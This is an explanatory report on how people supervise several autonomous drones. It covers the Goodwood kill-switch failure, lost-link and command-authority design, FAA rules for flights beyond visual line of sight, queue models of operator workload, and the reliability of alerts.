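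About 65 seconds after take-off, as the aircraft was beginning a climbing turn, it levelled off without a command from the pilot, who realized that he had lost control. The investigators concluded that the link between the ground and the aircraft had failed, probably because of radio interference or a fault on board, but could not establish which. The transmitter was set to a hundredth of the power the company had used on its flights in Australia, although the investigators expected this to be enough for the distance.

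The designers had decided that if the link failed, the aircraft should level itself and keep its last throttle setting, so that the pilot would have time to regain control. That setting came from a climb, so the aircraft kept climbing, at first at about 2,000 feet (600 metres) a minute. It reached roughly 8,000 feet and entered airspace where airliners wait to land at Gatwick. When its battery ran down after more than four minutes, it fell into a field 40 metres from occupied houses. Nobody was hurt.

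The only backup was a kill switch, a separate radio system meant to stop the motors by cutting power to the flight controller. The pilot alerted a colleague beside him, who tried to activate the switch from a laptop, but it had no effect. The investigators never found the exact reason. A relay (an electrically operated switch) and a power lead had come off the kill switch's circuit board, but the crash may have caused this, and the system worked when the investigators reattached the parts. The control box had also come from another aircraft that had landed hard the day before, and nobody had inspected it in detail.

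The kill switch had passed a test before take-off, but several design choices meant that it could then fail without anyone knowing until they needed it. Its link ran only from the ground to the aircraft, so the crew could not see whether the aircraft was still receiving. They had surveyed the site's signal strength for the flight controls but not for the kill switch, which used a different frequency. The designers had wired the relay so that the flight controller kept its power unless a working kill switch cut it off. A two-way link with a heartbeat would have revealed a lost signal or a dead receiver within seconds, though not necessarily a stuck relay.

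Even if the switch had worked, the crew might have used it too late. The company's calculations, which Britain's Civil Aviation Authority had checked, allowed no time for anyone to react. They assumed a height of 20 metres and a speed of 11 metres per second. Without power, the aircraft would fall for about 2 seconds and travel 22 metres horizontally. The buffer zone on the spectators' side was 45 metres wide, which left 23 metres, or 2.1 seconds, for someone to react. The crew had 4.8 seconds to react if they were to keep the aircraft from reaching the viewing platform, 75 metres from the display area.

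In that time, the pilot had to recognize the failure and tell his colleague, who had to enter a command on the laptop. The written procedure was slower still, because it required the pilot to try to regain the link before calling for the switch. The aircraft flew at up to 25 metres per second during the display. At that speed it would have travelled 50 metres while falling, so it could have crossed the whole buffer zone even if the crew had cut the power instantly. They would have had only about one second to keep it from reaching the platform.

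The AAIB considered it safer to cut the power automatically as soon as the control link failed. It also noted that if the designers had wired the relay the other way round, a failed kill switch would have brought the aircraft down. Both changes suit a display over ground cleared of people, but not a drone hovering above a swimmer and a rescue boat. What a drone should do when it loses its link therefore depends on where it is flying.

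### Who has authority when commands conflict

ASTM requires the link to prevent unauthorized ground stations from pairing with a drone or controlling it, but two authorized people can still give conflicting commands. Suppose a second operator arrives to take over the river search. The first tells Drone 2 to hold position, and the second, who has not noticed, tells it to resume its search. If the autopilot obeys the latest command, the drone flies off while the first operator still believes it is hovering.

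The usual remedy is to let only one station command a drone at a time, and to transfer control only when the receiving operator accepts it. *A Model for Mediating Multi-Modal Human Intent into Safe Maneuvers for UAVs* (Nelson, Alrajeh and colleagues, 2026) proposes an explicit pairing like this for DroneResponse. An operator sends a pairing request with their location, and the drone turns to face them and confirms before it takes manoeuvre requests. The drone then interprets directions from the operator's point of view, so "move right" makes it move to its own left.

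When one station has exclusive control of a drone, no other station can stop it if the controlling station fails or its operator is not paying attention. A designer could let any authorized station order the drone to hold position, but let only the controlling station release it. A mistaken order from another station would then interrupt the search, which is usually less harmful than being unable to stop the drone.

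The operator's commands can also conflict with the drone's own software. If the operator tells the autopilot to hold position but the mission software, which runs on a separate computer, keeps sending route points, the drone may pause and then fly on, even though both parts are working as designed. To prevent this, an operator's command has to stop the mission software from controlling the drone's movement until the operator hands control back, and the screen has to show whether the operator or the software has control.

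### From control sticks to "return"

As drones become more autonomous, operators give them coarser commands. A pilot using control sticks adjusts the aircraft's movement continuously and sees within a fraction of a second if it responds wrongly. An operator who commands "go there" chooses the destination and leaves the software to work out how to fly to it. "Hold" tells the drone to stay where it is, "return" lets the software choose the route and height, and "land" may also let it choose the exact spot.

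The more the software decides, the harder it is for the operator to know which manoeuvre to expect. A drone ordered to return may first climb to clear the trees, and an operator who expects it to turn towards home may think it has ignored the command. Showing the planned path on the screen would avoid this. An instruction such as "search the east bank" leaves so many decisions to the software that the operator may need several minutes to tell whether the drone is carrying it out.

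Coarse commands tolerate delay much better than manual control does. Half a second of radio delay makes little difference to a "return" command, but it makes flying by hand difficult because the pilot keeps correcting errors that are already out of date.

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has proposed rules for long-distance drone flights based on coarse commands. The proposal, *Normalizing Unmanned Aircraft Systems Beyond Visual Line of Sight Operations* (2025), usually known as Part 108, covers flights in which the drone is too far away for the people responsible for it to see. According to Holland & Knight (2025), a law firm, it would apply to drones that weigh up to 1,320 pounds (about 600 kilograms) with their payload and fly no higher than 400 feet (about 120 metres) above the ground. The FAA's *BVLOS Fact Sheet* includes public safety among the permitted purposes, so the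 rules could cover a river search.

Under this proposal, a flight coordinator would supervise the flight. DLA Piper's *FAA's proposed Part 108 BVLOS Rule* (2025) explains that coordinators would give high-level commands through automated systems with simplified interfaces and would not fly the aircraft directly. They would not need a remote pilot's certificate. An operations supervisor would be responsible for overall safety and staff training, according to Mondaq's *FAA Proposes New Rule to Normalize Beyond Visual Line of Sight Operations*.

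Industry groups and many drone companies objected that this effectively rules out manual piloting. According to DLA Piper, they argued that it would remove human intervention as a safety backstop and ground existing operations that rely on skilled pilots. The claim about human intervention is somewhat overstated, since a coordinator could still intervene with a command such as "return". But people would lose the ability to intervene when the automation behind that command has failed.

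The AAIB describes an accident in which a DJI Matrice M600, a commercial drone, had a compass error and reverted to manual flight. By the time its pilot realized that the drone was not responding to the "return to home" command, it had drifted out of sight, and it later hit the roof of a house. The investigators recommended that commercial drone companies specify how their pilots will stay competent at flying manually in case the automatic modes fail.

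The M600 accident supports the objection, but it also shows the limits of manual control. The pilot needed to take over while he could still see the drone, and under Part 108 the drone may be out of sight for most of the flight. A pilot would then have to fly from delayed pictures and telemetry, leaving any other drones unsupervised. At Goodwood, manual control did not help, because the pilot's commands no longer reached the aircraft. A manual backup is therefore most useful when the automation fails but the link still works and the pilot has a good view. A rule could require a manual backup for flights where those conditions are likely, such as inspections near the take-off point, but not for every delivery drone.

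The FAA has since reopened comments until 11 February 2026, but only on right of way and the devices that make aircraft electronically visible to each other, according to AVweb's *FAA Reopens Part 108 Comment Period on BVLOS Rule*. The final rule went to the White House's Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs on 10 July. Ryan (2026), in *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*, reported that it was still under review on 3 December 2026, with a legal deadline of 7 December. The coordinator's role in the final version may therefore differ from the proposal.

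### Checking the operator's own commands

Operators can also make mistakes, such as misjudging a distance, forgetting about another drone or confusing left and right. Nelson and colleagues therefore propose that drones treat an operator's input as a request and check it before moving. The operator can make the request by voice, gesture or on-screen button.

Software interprets the input and assigns the interpretation a confidence score. It then plans a short movement and checks it against the terrain, the predicted paths of nearby drones, any geofence, and limits on speed and distance. If the movement is unsafe, the software shortens it until it is safe, or rejects the request if no safe version exists. It keeps checking while the drone moves, and stops the drone in a hover if it detects or predicts a violation.

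Under the example limits, one request moves the drone at most 1 metre sideways or half a metre up or down, and the drone must stay within 5 metres of an anchor point. The anchor moves with each new command, so ten requests to go left could take the drone 10 metres. The boundary limits how far a single movement can go wrong, but an operator can still steer the drone towards danger in small steps. Protection then depends on the checks for terrain and other aircraft.

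Those checks require accurate and recent information. If the latest report from a neighbouring drone is too old, the software blocks the movement. This is usually sensible, because the neighbour could be anywhere nearby. But suppose Drone 3 loses its downlink and drifts towards Drone 2. The operator sees it on Drone 2's camera and tries to move Drone 2 out of the way, but the software blocks the command because Drone 3's last report is too old. The operator has better information than the software, so the check makes a collision more likely.

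The main argument for a direct override is that operators are most likely to intervene when the drone's sensors or software have got something wrong, and a check on their commands that uses the same sensors and software may repeat the error. The main argument against it is that a hurried operator, looking at a small picture from a moving camera, may be wrong. A direct command could then fly the drone into a cliff that the software would have avoided.

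The available evidence does not show which mistake is more common. Nelson and colleagues tested their prototype in a laboratory with a simple simulated drone, and the prototype stopped or limited the drone's movements when they put obstacles in the way. They had not yet modelled wind, errors in satellite positioning or radio delay, which are the conditions most likely to make the checks wrong. The tests show that software can block some bad commands, but not how often it would block good ones in the field.

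A designer can require fewer checks for some commands than for others. "Hold position" should pass with very few, because a hovering drone is usually safer than a moving one and the operator may have only seconds. The prototype's speech recognition produces its final result only after it detects silence, so an operator who shouts "stop" and keeps talking may delay the command. A physical button would avoid this delay.

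The software should fully check commands that move the drone closer to terrain or other aircraft. If it shortens or rejects such a command, it should immediately show the operator what it changed and why. Without that message, the operator would see an unexpected response and could easily mistake a rejected command for a lost link. For cases like the drifting Drone 3, the designer could also let the operator repeat a rejected command with a separate confirmation. This would override checks based on missing or old data, but not a reliable measurement that a cliff is two metres away.

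## Workload and the number of drones one person can supervise

A drone that stops within two seconds of a command may still fly on for minutes if its operator is busy with another drone and has not yet given the command. How often this happens depends on the number of drones and how much work each one requires. Workload is the demand this work places on the operator. Researchers usually measure it with ratings, physiological signals, a secondary task or the share of time the operator is busy.

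### What the measures miss

The best-known workload rating is the NASA Task Load Index, or NASA-TLX, which Sandra Hart and Lowell Staveland published in 1988. After a task, people rate its mental demand, physical demand and time pressure, their effort and frustration, and how well they think they did. In the full version, they also compare these six items in all 15 possible pairs and pick the one in each pair that added more to their workload. An item picked three times counts for a fifth of the overall score.

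A single workload score covers the whole mission, so an operator who had 18 quiet minutes and two overwhelming ones may report a moderate workload. An operator who never noticed that Drone 3 was in trouble may report that the work was easy.

Physiological signals don't depend on the operator's memory, and researchers can record them throughout a mission. Lim, Choi and Yang (2019), in *Adaptive Ground Control System of Multiple-UAV Operators in a Simulated Environment*, measured participants' pupil size, blinking and eye movement 60 times a second. Pupils tend to widen with mental effort but also in dim light, and heart rate rises in hot weather as well as under strain. Even a signal unaffected by light or heat shows only that the operator is working hard, and they may be concentrating on the wrong drone.

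A secondary task measures an operator's spare capacity. During the flight over the river, the incident commander might ask the operator by radio how many drones are above the water. If the answer usually takes 3 seconds and now takes 15, the operator has little attention to spare. But the questions add work, and some people keep answering promptly by neglecting the drones.

Utilisation is the share of the operator's time spent on tasks that require action. Researchers can calculate it from computer logs and easily include it in a mathematical model. However, 40 seconds spent confirming an obvious sighting counts the same as 40 seconds spent working out whether two drones have found the same person. Utilisation also doesn't show how long operators need to understand a drone's situation after switching to it. In *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, Cummings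 and Mitchell (2008) could tell from the cursor which drone a participant was working on, but not when the participant had understood that drone's situation.

### Fan-out

Fan-out is the number of vehicles one person can handle if everything goes to schedule. Researchers first used it for ground robots. It depends on two times:

- Neglect time, NT, is how long the operator can leave a drone alone before its performance drops below an acceptable level.
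- Interaction time, IT, is how long the operator needs to bring it back to that level.

After dealing with one drone, the operator has NT seconds before it needs attention again. In that time the operator can deal with NT/IT other drones. Adding the original drone gives

FO = NT/IT + 1.

In the river search, the neglect time is 240 seconds and the interaction time is 40 seconds, so the fan-out is 240/40 + 1 = 7 drones.

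The result depends on what level of performance is acceptable. If the incident commander accepts a drone hovering idle for a minute before anyone attends to it, neglect time rises to 300 seconds and fan-out to 8.5, without any improvement in the drones or the operator.

Seven drones would also keep the operator busy for every second of the mission. Each drone has a 280-second cycle (240 seconds alone and 40 with the operator), and seven 40-second interactions fill it completely. The drones would have to need attention exactly 40 seconds apart, and no interaction could last longer than 40 seconds. Fan-out is therefore an upper limit for a perfectly regular mission.

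### Calls that arrive at random

A queue model drops the perfect schedule. It treats the operator as a single server, like a shop with one till, and assumes that calls arrive at random and independently of each other. Handling times also vary around the 40-second average, with many short calls and a few long ones. Each drone calls once every 240 seconds on average, so with n drones the utilisation is

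ρ = n × 40/240.

The mean wait before the operator starts on a call is

40 × ρ/(1 − ρ) seconds.

With four drones, utilisation is 0.67 and the mean wait is 80 seconds. The operator is idle for a third of the time, but calls still have to wait because they arrive at random and often bunch together. Two calls in three arrive while the operator is already dealing with something, and the operator can't use earlier idle time to handle them.

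What matters for a veto is how often the wait is too long. In the float delivery, the flight takes 90 seconds and a veto takes 20, so the operator has to start within 70 seconds. In this model, the share of calls that wait longer than t seconds is ρ × e^(−(1 − ρ)t/40), which gives the following results:

| Drones | Utilisation | Mean wait | Calls that wait more than 70 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
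| 2 | 0.33 | 20 s | 10% |
| 3 | 0.50 | 40 s | 21% |
| 4 | 0.67 | 80 s | 37% |
| 5 | 0.83 | 200 s | 62% |
| 6 | 1.00 | no stable value | no stable value |

With four drones, if the operator takes calls in order of arrival, more than a third of float deliveries would be too late to stop by the time the operator looked at them. A good alert could move a delivery to the front of the queue, but the operator would still have to interrupt or finish the current call. With six drones, calls arrive on average as fast as the operator can handle them, so the operator never clears the backlog from a busy spell, and the waits keep growing.

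Part of the disagreement with fan-out comes from this randomness. If every call took exactly 40 seconds, the mean waits would halve, to 40 seconds for four drones and 100 for five, but six would still be too many. The remaining difference, between a limit of six and a limit of seven, arises because a drone's 240 seconds start again in the fan-out model only after the operator has finished with it, whereas calls in the queue model keep arriving at the same rate however many are already waiting. In the queue model, a drone waiting for a decision about a sighting can add a second call by reporting a low battery.

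Engineers also model a mechanic who looks after several machines, where a machine waiting for repair cannot break down again. Applied to the river, this model gives much shorter mean waits, about 22 seconds for four drones and 64 seconds for seven, and the queue can never hold more calls than there are drones. It suits an approval arrangement better, because a drone hovering until it gets an answer raises few new problems. The first model is closer to a veto arrangement, where the drone flies on and runs into new situations while its last call is still waiting.

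A call that the operator can veto drops out of the queue once its veto window closes, even if the operator hasn't checked it. A short queue is therefore poor evidence that the operator is keeping up, because several actions may have already gone ahead unchecked.

Fan-out can also give the same score to improvements that reduce waiting by different amounts. Either halving the interaction time to 20 seconds or doubling the neglect time to 480 seconds raises fan-out from 7 to 13. In the queue with four drones, either change reduces utilisation to 0.33, but the mean wait falls to 10 seconds with shorter calls and only to 20 seconds with rarer calls. A clearer picture of each sighting may therefore reduce waiting more than a cap on how often the drones can call.

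### Waiting that nobody notices

Cummings and Mitchell corrected the fan-out formula by adding waiting time, WT, to the interaction time:

FO = NT/(IT + WT) + 1.

Waiting time is the time a drone spends in the queue while the operator deals with others, plus the time it needs attention without the operator realizing it.

The queue's mean waits can be put into this formula. With three drones, the mean wait is 40 seconds and the corrected fan-out is 240/80 + 1 = 4, so three drones are within the limit. With four, the mean wait is 80 seconds and the corrected fan-out is 240/120 + 1 = 3, so four are too many. The mechanic's model gives higher limits, 4.9 with four drones and 4.3 with five, so the operator could manage four drones but not five.

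These figures still assume that the operator notices immediately whenever a drone needs attention. If noticing takes 30 seconds on average (an illustrative figure), the limit falls to 3.6 drones even in the mechanic's model, so four are too many.

Cummings and Mitchell analysed waiting times to find out how large such delays are. They used the same set-up as the experiment by Mitchell, Cummings and Sheridan described earlier, with three people for each type of automated help. Time lost to unnoticed problems averaged 264 seconds, compared with 35 seconds for queueing and 82 seconds for the interactions themselves. Typically, a participant forgot to fire and left a drone circling, or let a drone fly into a threat area without trying to redirect it. Unnoticed problems made up 63% of waiting time in the session with seven changes of plan and 72% in the session with 13.

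Including the waits lowered the predicted capacity by 36% to 67%, depending on the type of automated help. The reduction was smallest under management by exception, but participants still overlooked drones that needed a new plan. If the same percentages applied to the river case, the limit of seven drones would fall to between two and four.

There are good reasons not to apply these results so directly. The groups were very small, and Cummings and Mitchell warn against carrying the results over to other tasks. They also counted a problem as unnoticed whenever a drone needed attention and the participant was doing nothing. Someone who had seen the problem and was working out a solution would have looked the same in the logs, so the 264 seconds probably include some thinking time. However, thinking would have to account for most of the 264 seconds to bring the figure down to the 35 seconds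 spent in queues.

### A ceiling of about 70%

Human-factors researchers often plan for operators to be busy no more than about 70% of the time. Cummings and Mitchell cite three earlier studies for the claim that performance gets significantly worse above this level. One of the three was Cummings's own experiment with Stephanie Guerlain, so the support is not entirely independent.

The queue model makes a ceiling of this kind plausible, but gives no particular reason to set it at 70%. With 40-second calls, the mean wait is 93 seconds at 70% utilisation, 160 seconds at 80% and 360 seconds at 90%, so it rises more and more steeply but never jumps suddenly. The right ceiling therefore depends on how long a call can safely wait. A ceiling of 80% may be fine for a drone that has found a hat on the bank, but a float delivery with 70 seconds to spare may need one below 50%.

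Four drones over the river keep the operator busy for 67% of the time, just under the ceiling. That figure covers only handling calls, and the operator is also supposed to watch the drones that haven't called. Looking at each of the four for five seconds once a minute takes 20 seconds a minute, or another 33%, which leaves no time for talking to the incident commander. The operator must either stop checking the quiet drones, which makes unnoticed problems more likely, or let calls wait even longer. Very low workload can also make people perform worse, as *Mixed Initiative Systems for Human-Swarm Interaction* (2018) notes in a review of earlier experiments.

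### Why published limits differ so much

Published limits vary widely, largely because researchers have counted different tasks as supervision. After improving the health display in the study described earlier, Porat and colleagues gave their operators ten drones instead of five, and the operators found most faults as quickly as before. The researchers then grouped the health values into four categories and added drones until each operator had 20. They concluded that an experienced operator can check the health of up to 15 drones. The limit was three when operators also had to manage the missions and cameras.

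With more than three drones, teams generally did better than one person supervising the same number, except when the tasks were similar or the search areas overlapped, because team members then had to spend time coordinating. In a river search with four drones, either a team or a single operator could do better. The drones all do the same job along one stretch of water, which favours a single operator, but somebody also has to assess sightings, and three drones were already enough for one person doing that kind of work.

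Missiles are easier to supervise than search drones. *Supervisory Control of Unmanned Vehicles*, a US Army review by Chen, Barnes and Harper-Sciarini (2010), reports that participants in Cummings and Guerlain's experiment could handle 16 missiles in flight before their performance dropped. Porat and colleagues cite the same experiment for a limit of 12 vehicles, which shows how imprecisely papers cite such limits. The participants had to choose which missile to redirect to a new target, and under time pressure they often picked an adequate one rather than the best one. Assigning more vehicles to each operator may therefore lower the quality of decisions well before operators fail to make any.

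### One person with 100 robots

*Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (Adams, Hamell and Walker, 2023) concludes emphatically that one person can. The study examined the final field exercise of OFFSET (Offensive Swarm-Enabled Tactics), a programme of the American military research agency DARPA. The exercise took place in November 2021 at an urban training site at Fort Campbell, a US Army base. Two trained commanders from the researchers' own team took turns directing a mixed swarm of ground vehicles and small drones.

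The commander wore a virtual-reality headset that showed the site as a three-dimensional model, and had no direct view of the robots. The commander mostly gave orders to groups of robots. If the commander ordered a survey of a building, software chose suitable vehicles nearby and sent them there, and the vehicles planned their own routes. When a drone's battery ran low, another could replace it automatically. The team had already prepared mission plans and tested them in simulation, so the commander could start a whole phase of the mission with one instruction.

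An algorithm estimated the commanders' workload throughout by combining measurements of cognitive, speech, auditory and physical load with modelled values for visual load. It classed 3.2% of 12,181 usable estimates as overload. The commanders crossed the overload threshold frequently but still completed their missions. They were overloaded "just for a few minutes at a time", Adams said in Mobility Engineering Technology's *One Person Can Supervise a Swarm of 100 Unmanned Autonomous Vehicles*.

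An operator with a veto who is overloaded for three minutes could miss the entire 90-second flight of a float, even if the other 97% of the mission was comfortable. The exercise also measured whether commanders could complete missions, not whether they could have stopped one robot out of 100 from making a mistake. It had only two commanders, both from the team that built the system, so we can infer little from it about how other people would cope.

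Under the queue model, one person can supervise 100 robots only if each robot rarely calls. If each called as often as a river drone does, the calls would keep nearly 17 operators busy full time. For one operator to stay below 70% utilisation with 40-second calls, each robot could call only once every 95 minutes. The OFFSET commanders could manage because they directed groups and plans, while software handled most of what individual robots needed. One person can therefore direct far more robots than they can check individually, and the difference matters most when a single robot can do serious harm.

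Adams told IEEE Spectrum that another reason earlier studies found lower limits is that they mostly used ground robots, which have to get past kerbs and other obstacles that drones can often fly over. This can only be part of the explanation, because the OFFSET swarm also included ground robots.

### Three air taxis in controlled airspace

Wisk Aero, a subsidiary of Boeing, is developing a four-passenger air taxi with no cockpit and wants one supervisor on the ground to oversee three aircraft. AINonline (2026) reports that the company considers this ratio essential to making its service affordable. In July 2026, Wisk and NASA announced that they had tried the ratio in simulation.

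The set-up was more realistic than most drone experiments in that the supervisor had to deal with air traffic controllers. *Wisk, NASA Test Single Ground Operator for Three Autonomous Aircraft* (Ryan, 2026) describes how engineers linked Wisk's laboratory to NASA's air traffic control simulator in California. The three aircraft flew set routes between two San Francisco Bay Area airports among simulated conventional traffic, and the two organizations added contingencies for the supervisor to handle. The researchers measured how quickly supervisors answered the controllers, how long tasks were delayed and how well supervisors kept track of events. They also collected ratings on the NASA-TLX and the Bedford scale, which measures how much spare capacity a person had left.

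Response times are a particularly useful measure of workload because answering a controller is a secondary task that the job already includes. These calls also limit how much automation can reduce workload. Better flight software may reduce how often an aircraft needs its supervisor, but controllers will still call as long as they expect a person to answer.

Ryan gives no scores or response times, so the exercise is weak evidence that one person can manage three aircraft. It also tested the ratio that Wisk's business depends on. Earlier NASA findings, presented in January 2026, suggested that monitoring more than four aircraft at once could overwhelm one person, according to Aerospace America. Three would leave a small margin. With passengers on board, however, that margin should be judged by how supervisors cope when two aircraft have problems at once, which an average rating would not show.

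### Software that helps the operator choose

An operator with several drones waiting for attention can miss deadlines by handling them in the wrong order. Suppose a task takes 3 seconds, and one drone has 2 seconds left while another has 4. An operator who starts with the more urgent drone will fail at both tasks. Skipping that drone leaves enough time to complete the other's task. Lim and colleagues built a ground station that did this calculation, using the mission's state and the operator's gaze to suggest which drone to deal with next. It also showed the remaining time on a bar that turned red for the last five seconds.

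In a comparison of an adaptive station with a conventional one, thirty volunteers supervised six simulated drones and had to decide in 170 short tasks whether a picture contained a target. With the adaptive station, they completed 97.3% of the tasks instead of 95.4% and got 90.4% right instead of 88.4%. Both gains were statistically significant, but each amounts to only about three tasks out of 170. Pupil size also suggested a lower workload. The volunteers were already doing well with the conventional station, which left little room for improvement, so the study can't show how much the adaptive station would help someone who was failing to keep up.

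*Advising Agent for Supporting Human-Multi-Drone Team Collaboration* (Barr, Levy and colleagues, 2025) tested a more ambitious assistant in a search-and-rescue simulation with six drones. When a drone detected a person with fairly high confidence, it stopped and waited for the operator. When its confidence was lower, it searched further and sent an alert that expired after a while. The assistant suggested up to three next actions, such as handling a particular alert or changing the height and speed of the search. To estimate which actions would improve results later in the mission, the researchers trained a model on about 1,000 slightly altered copies of recorded human missions.

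Forty people took part, some only to provide the recordings. The others each completed four 20-minute searches, two with the assistant and two without. With it, they found 20% more targets and their drones covered 26.2% more of the area. They also changed the search settings an average of 6.75 times, compared with 2.25 times without it. The evidence for the increase in area is much stronger than for the increase in targets, which had p = 0.04 on a one-sided test and would have about 0.08 on the more usual two-sided test.

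NASA-TLX workload scores hardly changed, at 57.5 with the assistant and 58.9 without. Participants may have used the effort they saved to improve the search. If so, a designer who looked only at the ratings would miss this benefit. Participants also thought they could manage 7.5 drones with the assistant and 6.8 without it. These were only their own estimates, and the same people had found fewer targets without help when they had six drones. Operators allowed to choose their own number of drones would probably choose too many.

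The recordings made without the assistant also show that operators who took longer to deal with a stuck drone typically found fewer targets. This may be because weaker operators were slower at everything, but delays also reduce the time a drone spends searching.

### What American rules allow

Part 107, the FAA's main rule for small drones, limits a pilot to one aircraft at a time unless the agency grants a waiver. In September 2025 the FAA allowed the Las Vegas police to have one pilot oversee up to four drones, according to *The BVLOS revolution continues*, a sponsored article by Skydio, which makes those drones. The New York Power Authority received a similar approval in January 2026. The FAA later set up a faster process for public safety organizations, and 12 more agencies obtained waivers, including the police in New York City and San Francisco. The four-drone limit doesn't apply to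 delivery companies, which work under separate approvals.

The waivers build on conditions the FAA already used for single drones flying out of the pilot's sight. The drones typically stay below 200 feet (60 metres) or within 50 feet of a structure, and they receive position signals from nearby crewed aircraft. The pilot can use the software to pause all the drones, make them descend or send them home with a single click. This helps when something endangers every drone at once, such as a low-flying helicopter, because the pilot doesn't have to give the same command four times.

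Four drones also came out near the 70% ceiling in the river example, but this is a coincidence, since the example's call rates are invented. Skydio writes that the FAA requires applicants to explain how a pilot can supervise several drones without reducing safety, and says its automation makes this possible. Skydio has an interest in this claim as the manufacturer, and it presents no measurements of pilots' workload.

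Some of the uses it describes demand little of the pilot. A pilot may send a second drone to relieve one whose battery is low, or dispatch one to a new emergency while another flies home. In both cases, up to two drones are in the air but only one needs much attention. Four drones all searching a river would be far more work, even though the same limit of four permits both kinds of use. A police force could check its own margin by logging how long each call waits before the pilot opens it, and reduce the number of drones when too many calls wait longer than the time allowed for a veto.

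## Alerts: when to call the operator, and how

An operator who spends two-thirds of a mission handling calls from some drones has little time to check the others. Alerts, signals the system sends to get the operator's attention, reduce the need for that checking. The software has to decide from imperfect measurements when to send one.

The decision usually depends on a threshold. The software turns its measurements into a score, such as how confident the image recognition is that a person is in the water, and raises an alert when the score passes a set value. There are four possible outcomes:

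- A hit is an alert when there is a hazard.
- A miss is silence when there is a hazard.
- A false alarm is an alert when there is no hazard.
- A correct silence is silence when there is no hazard.

Lowering the alert threshold reduces misses but increases false alarms. Only a better detector can reduce both. Wickens, Dixon and Johnson (2006), in *Imperfect Diagnostic Automation*, therefore treat a system's reliability and its threshold setting as separate properties.

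### Why most alerts about a rare hazard are false

Suppose a drone drifts dangerously close to the canyon wall in 1 of every 1,000 minutes of flight. A detector raises an alert in 95% of those minutes, and in 2% of the safe ones. All three figures are illustrative. Over 100,000 minutes of flight, the detector would produce these results:

| | Hazard (100 minutes) | No hazard (99,900 minutes) |
|---|---|---|
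| Alert | 95 hits | 1,998 false alarms |
| Silence | 5 misses | 97,902 correct silences |

Only 95 of the 2,093 alerts are real, which is about 4.5%, or one in 22. In general, if p is the share of minutes with a hazard, h the hit rate and f the false-alarm rate, the share of alerts that are real is

p × h / (p × h + (1 − p) × f).

This is called the base-rate problem. The detector rarely raises a false alarm in any given safe minute, but there are so many safe minutes that false alarms far outnumber hazards.

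Four drones fly a combined 240 minutes an hour, so the river operator would get about five false alarms an hour and a real alert roughly every four and a half hours. At 40 seconds each, the false alarms would take just over three minutes an hour. The operator has time to check them, but will also learn that this alert is almost always false.

The designer could raise the threshold until half of the alerts were real, but the same detector would then catch only about 69% of hazards instead of 95%. This estimate assumes the standard model of signal detection, in which the scores for hazardous and safe minutes follow two bell curves of equal width.

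Requiring a second sensor to confirm each alert before the operator hears it would work better. If that sensor confirmed 90% of real alerts and 5% of false ones, about 46% of the alerts the operator heard would be real, and the system would still catch 86% of hazards. However, this works only if the two sensors' errors are independent, and mist that causes errors in an ordinary camera may also cause them in a thermal one.

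A detector can be worth having even if only 4.5% of its alerts are real. Each real alert comes with 21 false ones, which take up 14 minutes of the operator's time in total. That is little time to spend on preventing a drone from hitting the rescue boat, but a lot to spend on finding a hat on the bank. This calculation assumes that the operator takes the twenty-second alert as seriously as the first.

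### Compliance and reliance

Researchers distinguish two ways of depending on an alert system. Compliance is acting when the alert sounds, and reliance is relaxing and attending to something else when it is silent.

False alarms reduce compliance. People who have answered many of them respond more slowly or stop responding, which is often called alarm fatigue. If the river operator began to ignore half of the alerts, the share of hazards that anyone acted on would fall from 95% to less than 48%, even with the same detector.

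Misses reduce an operator's reliance on the alert software. An operator who finds a problem that the software missed will start checking the drones directly again, which may be sensible but leaves less attention for everything else.

Dixon and Wickens (2006), in *Automation Reliability in Unmanned Aerial Vehicle Control*, tested the effects of false alarms and misses in two simulator experiments, with 32 and 24 participants. Participants flew a drone through a series of mission legs while searching for targets and monitoring the aircraft's systems for failures. Some had an automated aid for the monitoring. When the aid was unreliable, false alarms were associated with poorer handling of the failures, and misses with poorer performance on the other tasks.

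An eye-tracking experiment helps explain the second result. *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*, by Wickens, Dixon and colleagues, compared four groups. One had no aid, one had a perfect aid, and two had aids that were right 60% of the time. One of the imperfect aids had a low alert threshold, to produce false alarms, and the other had a high threshold, to produce misses. Misses led participants to give more attention to the raw readings, and their other work suffered.

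These results suggest that fault logs are not enough to judge an alert system. An operator who doesn't trust the system to report faults may catch every fault and still search the river badly, and the log would not show the poor search.

Dixon and Wickens's data only partly support a clean division between the two effects. An operator who has stopped believing the alerts also has to check the drones directly, so false alarms can take up attention as well as slow the response. An aid that is wrong 40% of the time is far worse than most designers would accept, so the experiments show the direction of the effects better than their likely size in a finished product.

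### When the alerts are good

Accurate alerts can also lead operators to stop looking at anything else. In *Show Me What's Wrong*, Bahodi, van Berkel and colleagues (2024) had novices, mainly students, supervise three or six simulated robots on a map, with and without warnings, which appeared as icons in a list beside the map. Each of the four combinations lasted two and a half minutes. Every five seconds a robot started to drift off its path, and six seconds later it either corrected itself or stopped, unless the participant had already steered it back.

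The researchers analysed data from 21 people, after excluding one who had chosen never to intervene. The warnings shortened the average response to a drifting robot by 2.1 seconds with six robots, a third of the time available, and by about one second with three. With six robots, participants let a median of two robots stop when they had no warnings and a median of zero when they had them.

More than half of the participants said that when they had warnings, they used the map mainly to steer robots back rather than to monitor them. One described answering a warning, returning to the list and finding that another robot had already gone off track. The habit did little harm in this experiment, because drifting was the only thing that could go wrong and the warnings covered it. If the drones were flying over a river, an operator with the same habit would miss anything the software has no alert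 for, such as someone on the bank waving at a drone.

The experiment was short, and problems came up far more often than they would on a real mission. It is good evidence that warnings speed up responses when problems are frequent, but it can't show whether people would still respond quickly to the first alert in an hour. Bahodi and colleagues recommend designs that keep the whole situation in view, and some participants suggested putting the warnings on the map. This seems the easiest remedy to try, and an operator who looks at the map for a warning would at least see the neighbouring drones.

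### How reliable an aid has to be

Wickens and Dixon (2007), in *The Benefits of Imperfect Diagnostic Automation*, combined the results of 20 studies and estimated that people tend to do worse with an aid than without it if the aid is right less than about 70% of the time. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, which concerns cockpit displays of air traffic, puts the threshold at around 75%.

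The difference between 70% and 75% matters less than what the percentage measures. The river detector is right in 98% of all minutes, well above either figure, yet only 4.5% of its alerts are real. A detector that never alerted would be right in 99.9% of minutes. When hazards are rare, overall accuracy mostly reflects the minutes in which the detector was correctly silent, so it barely indicates whether an alert deserves attention.

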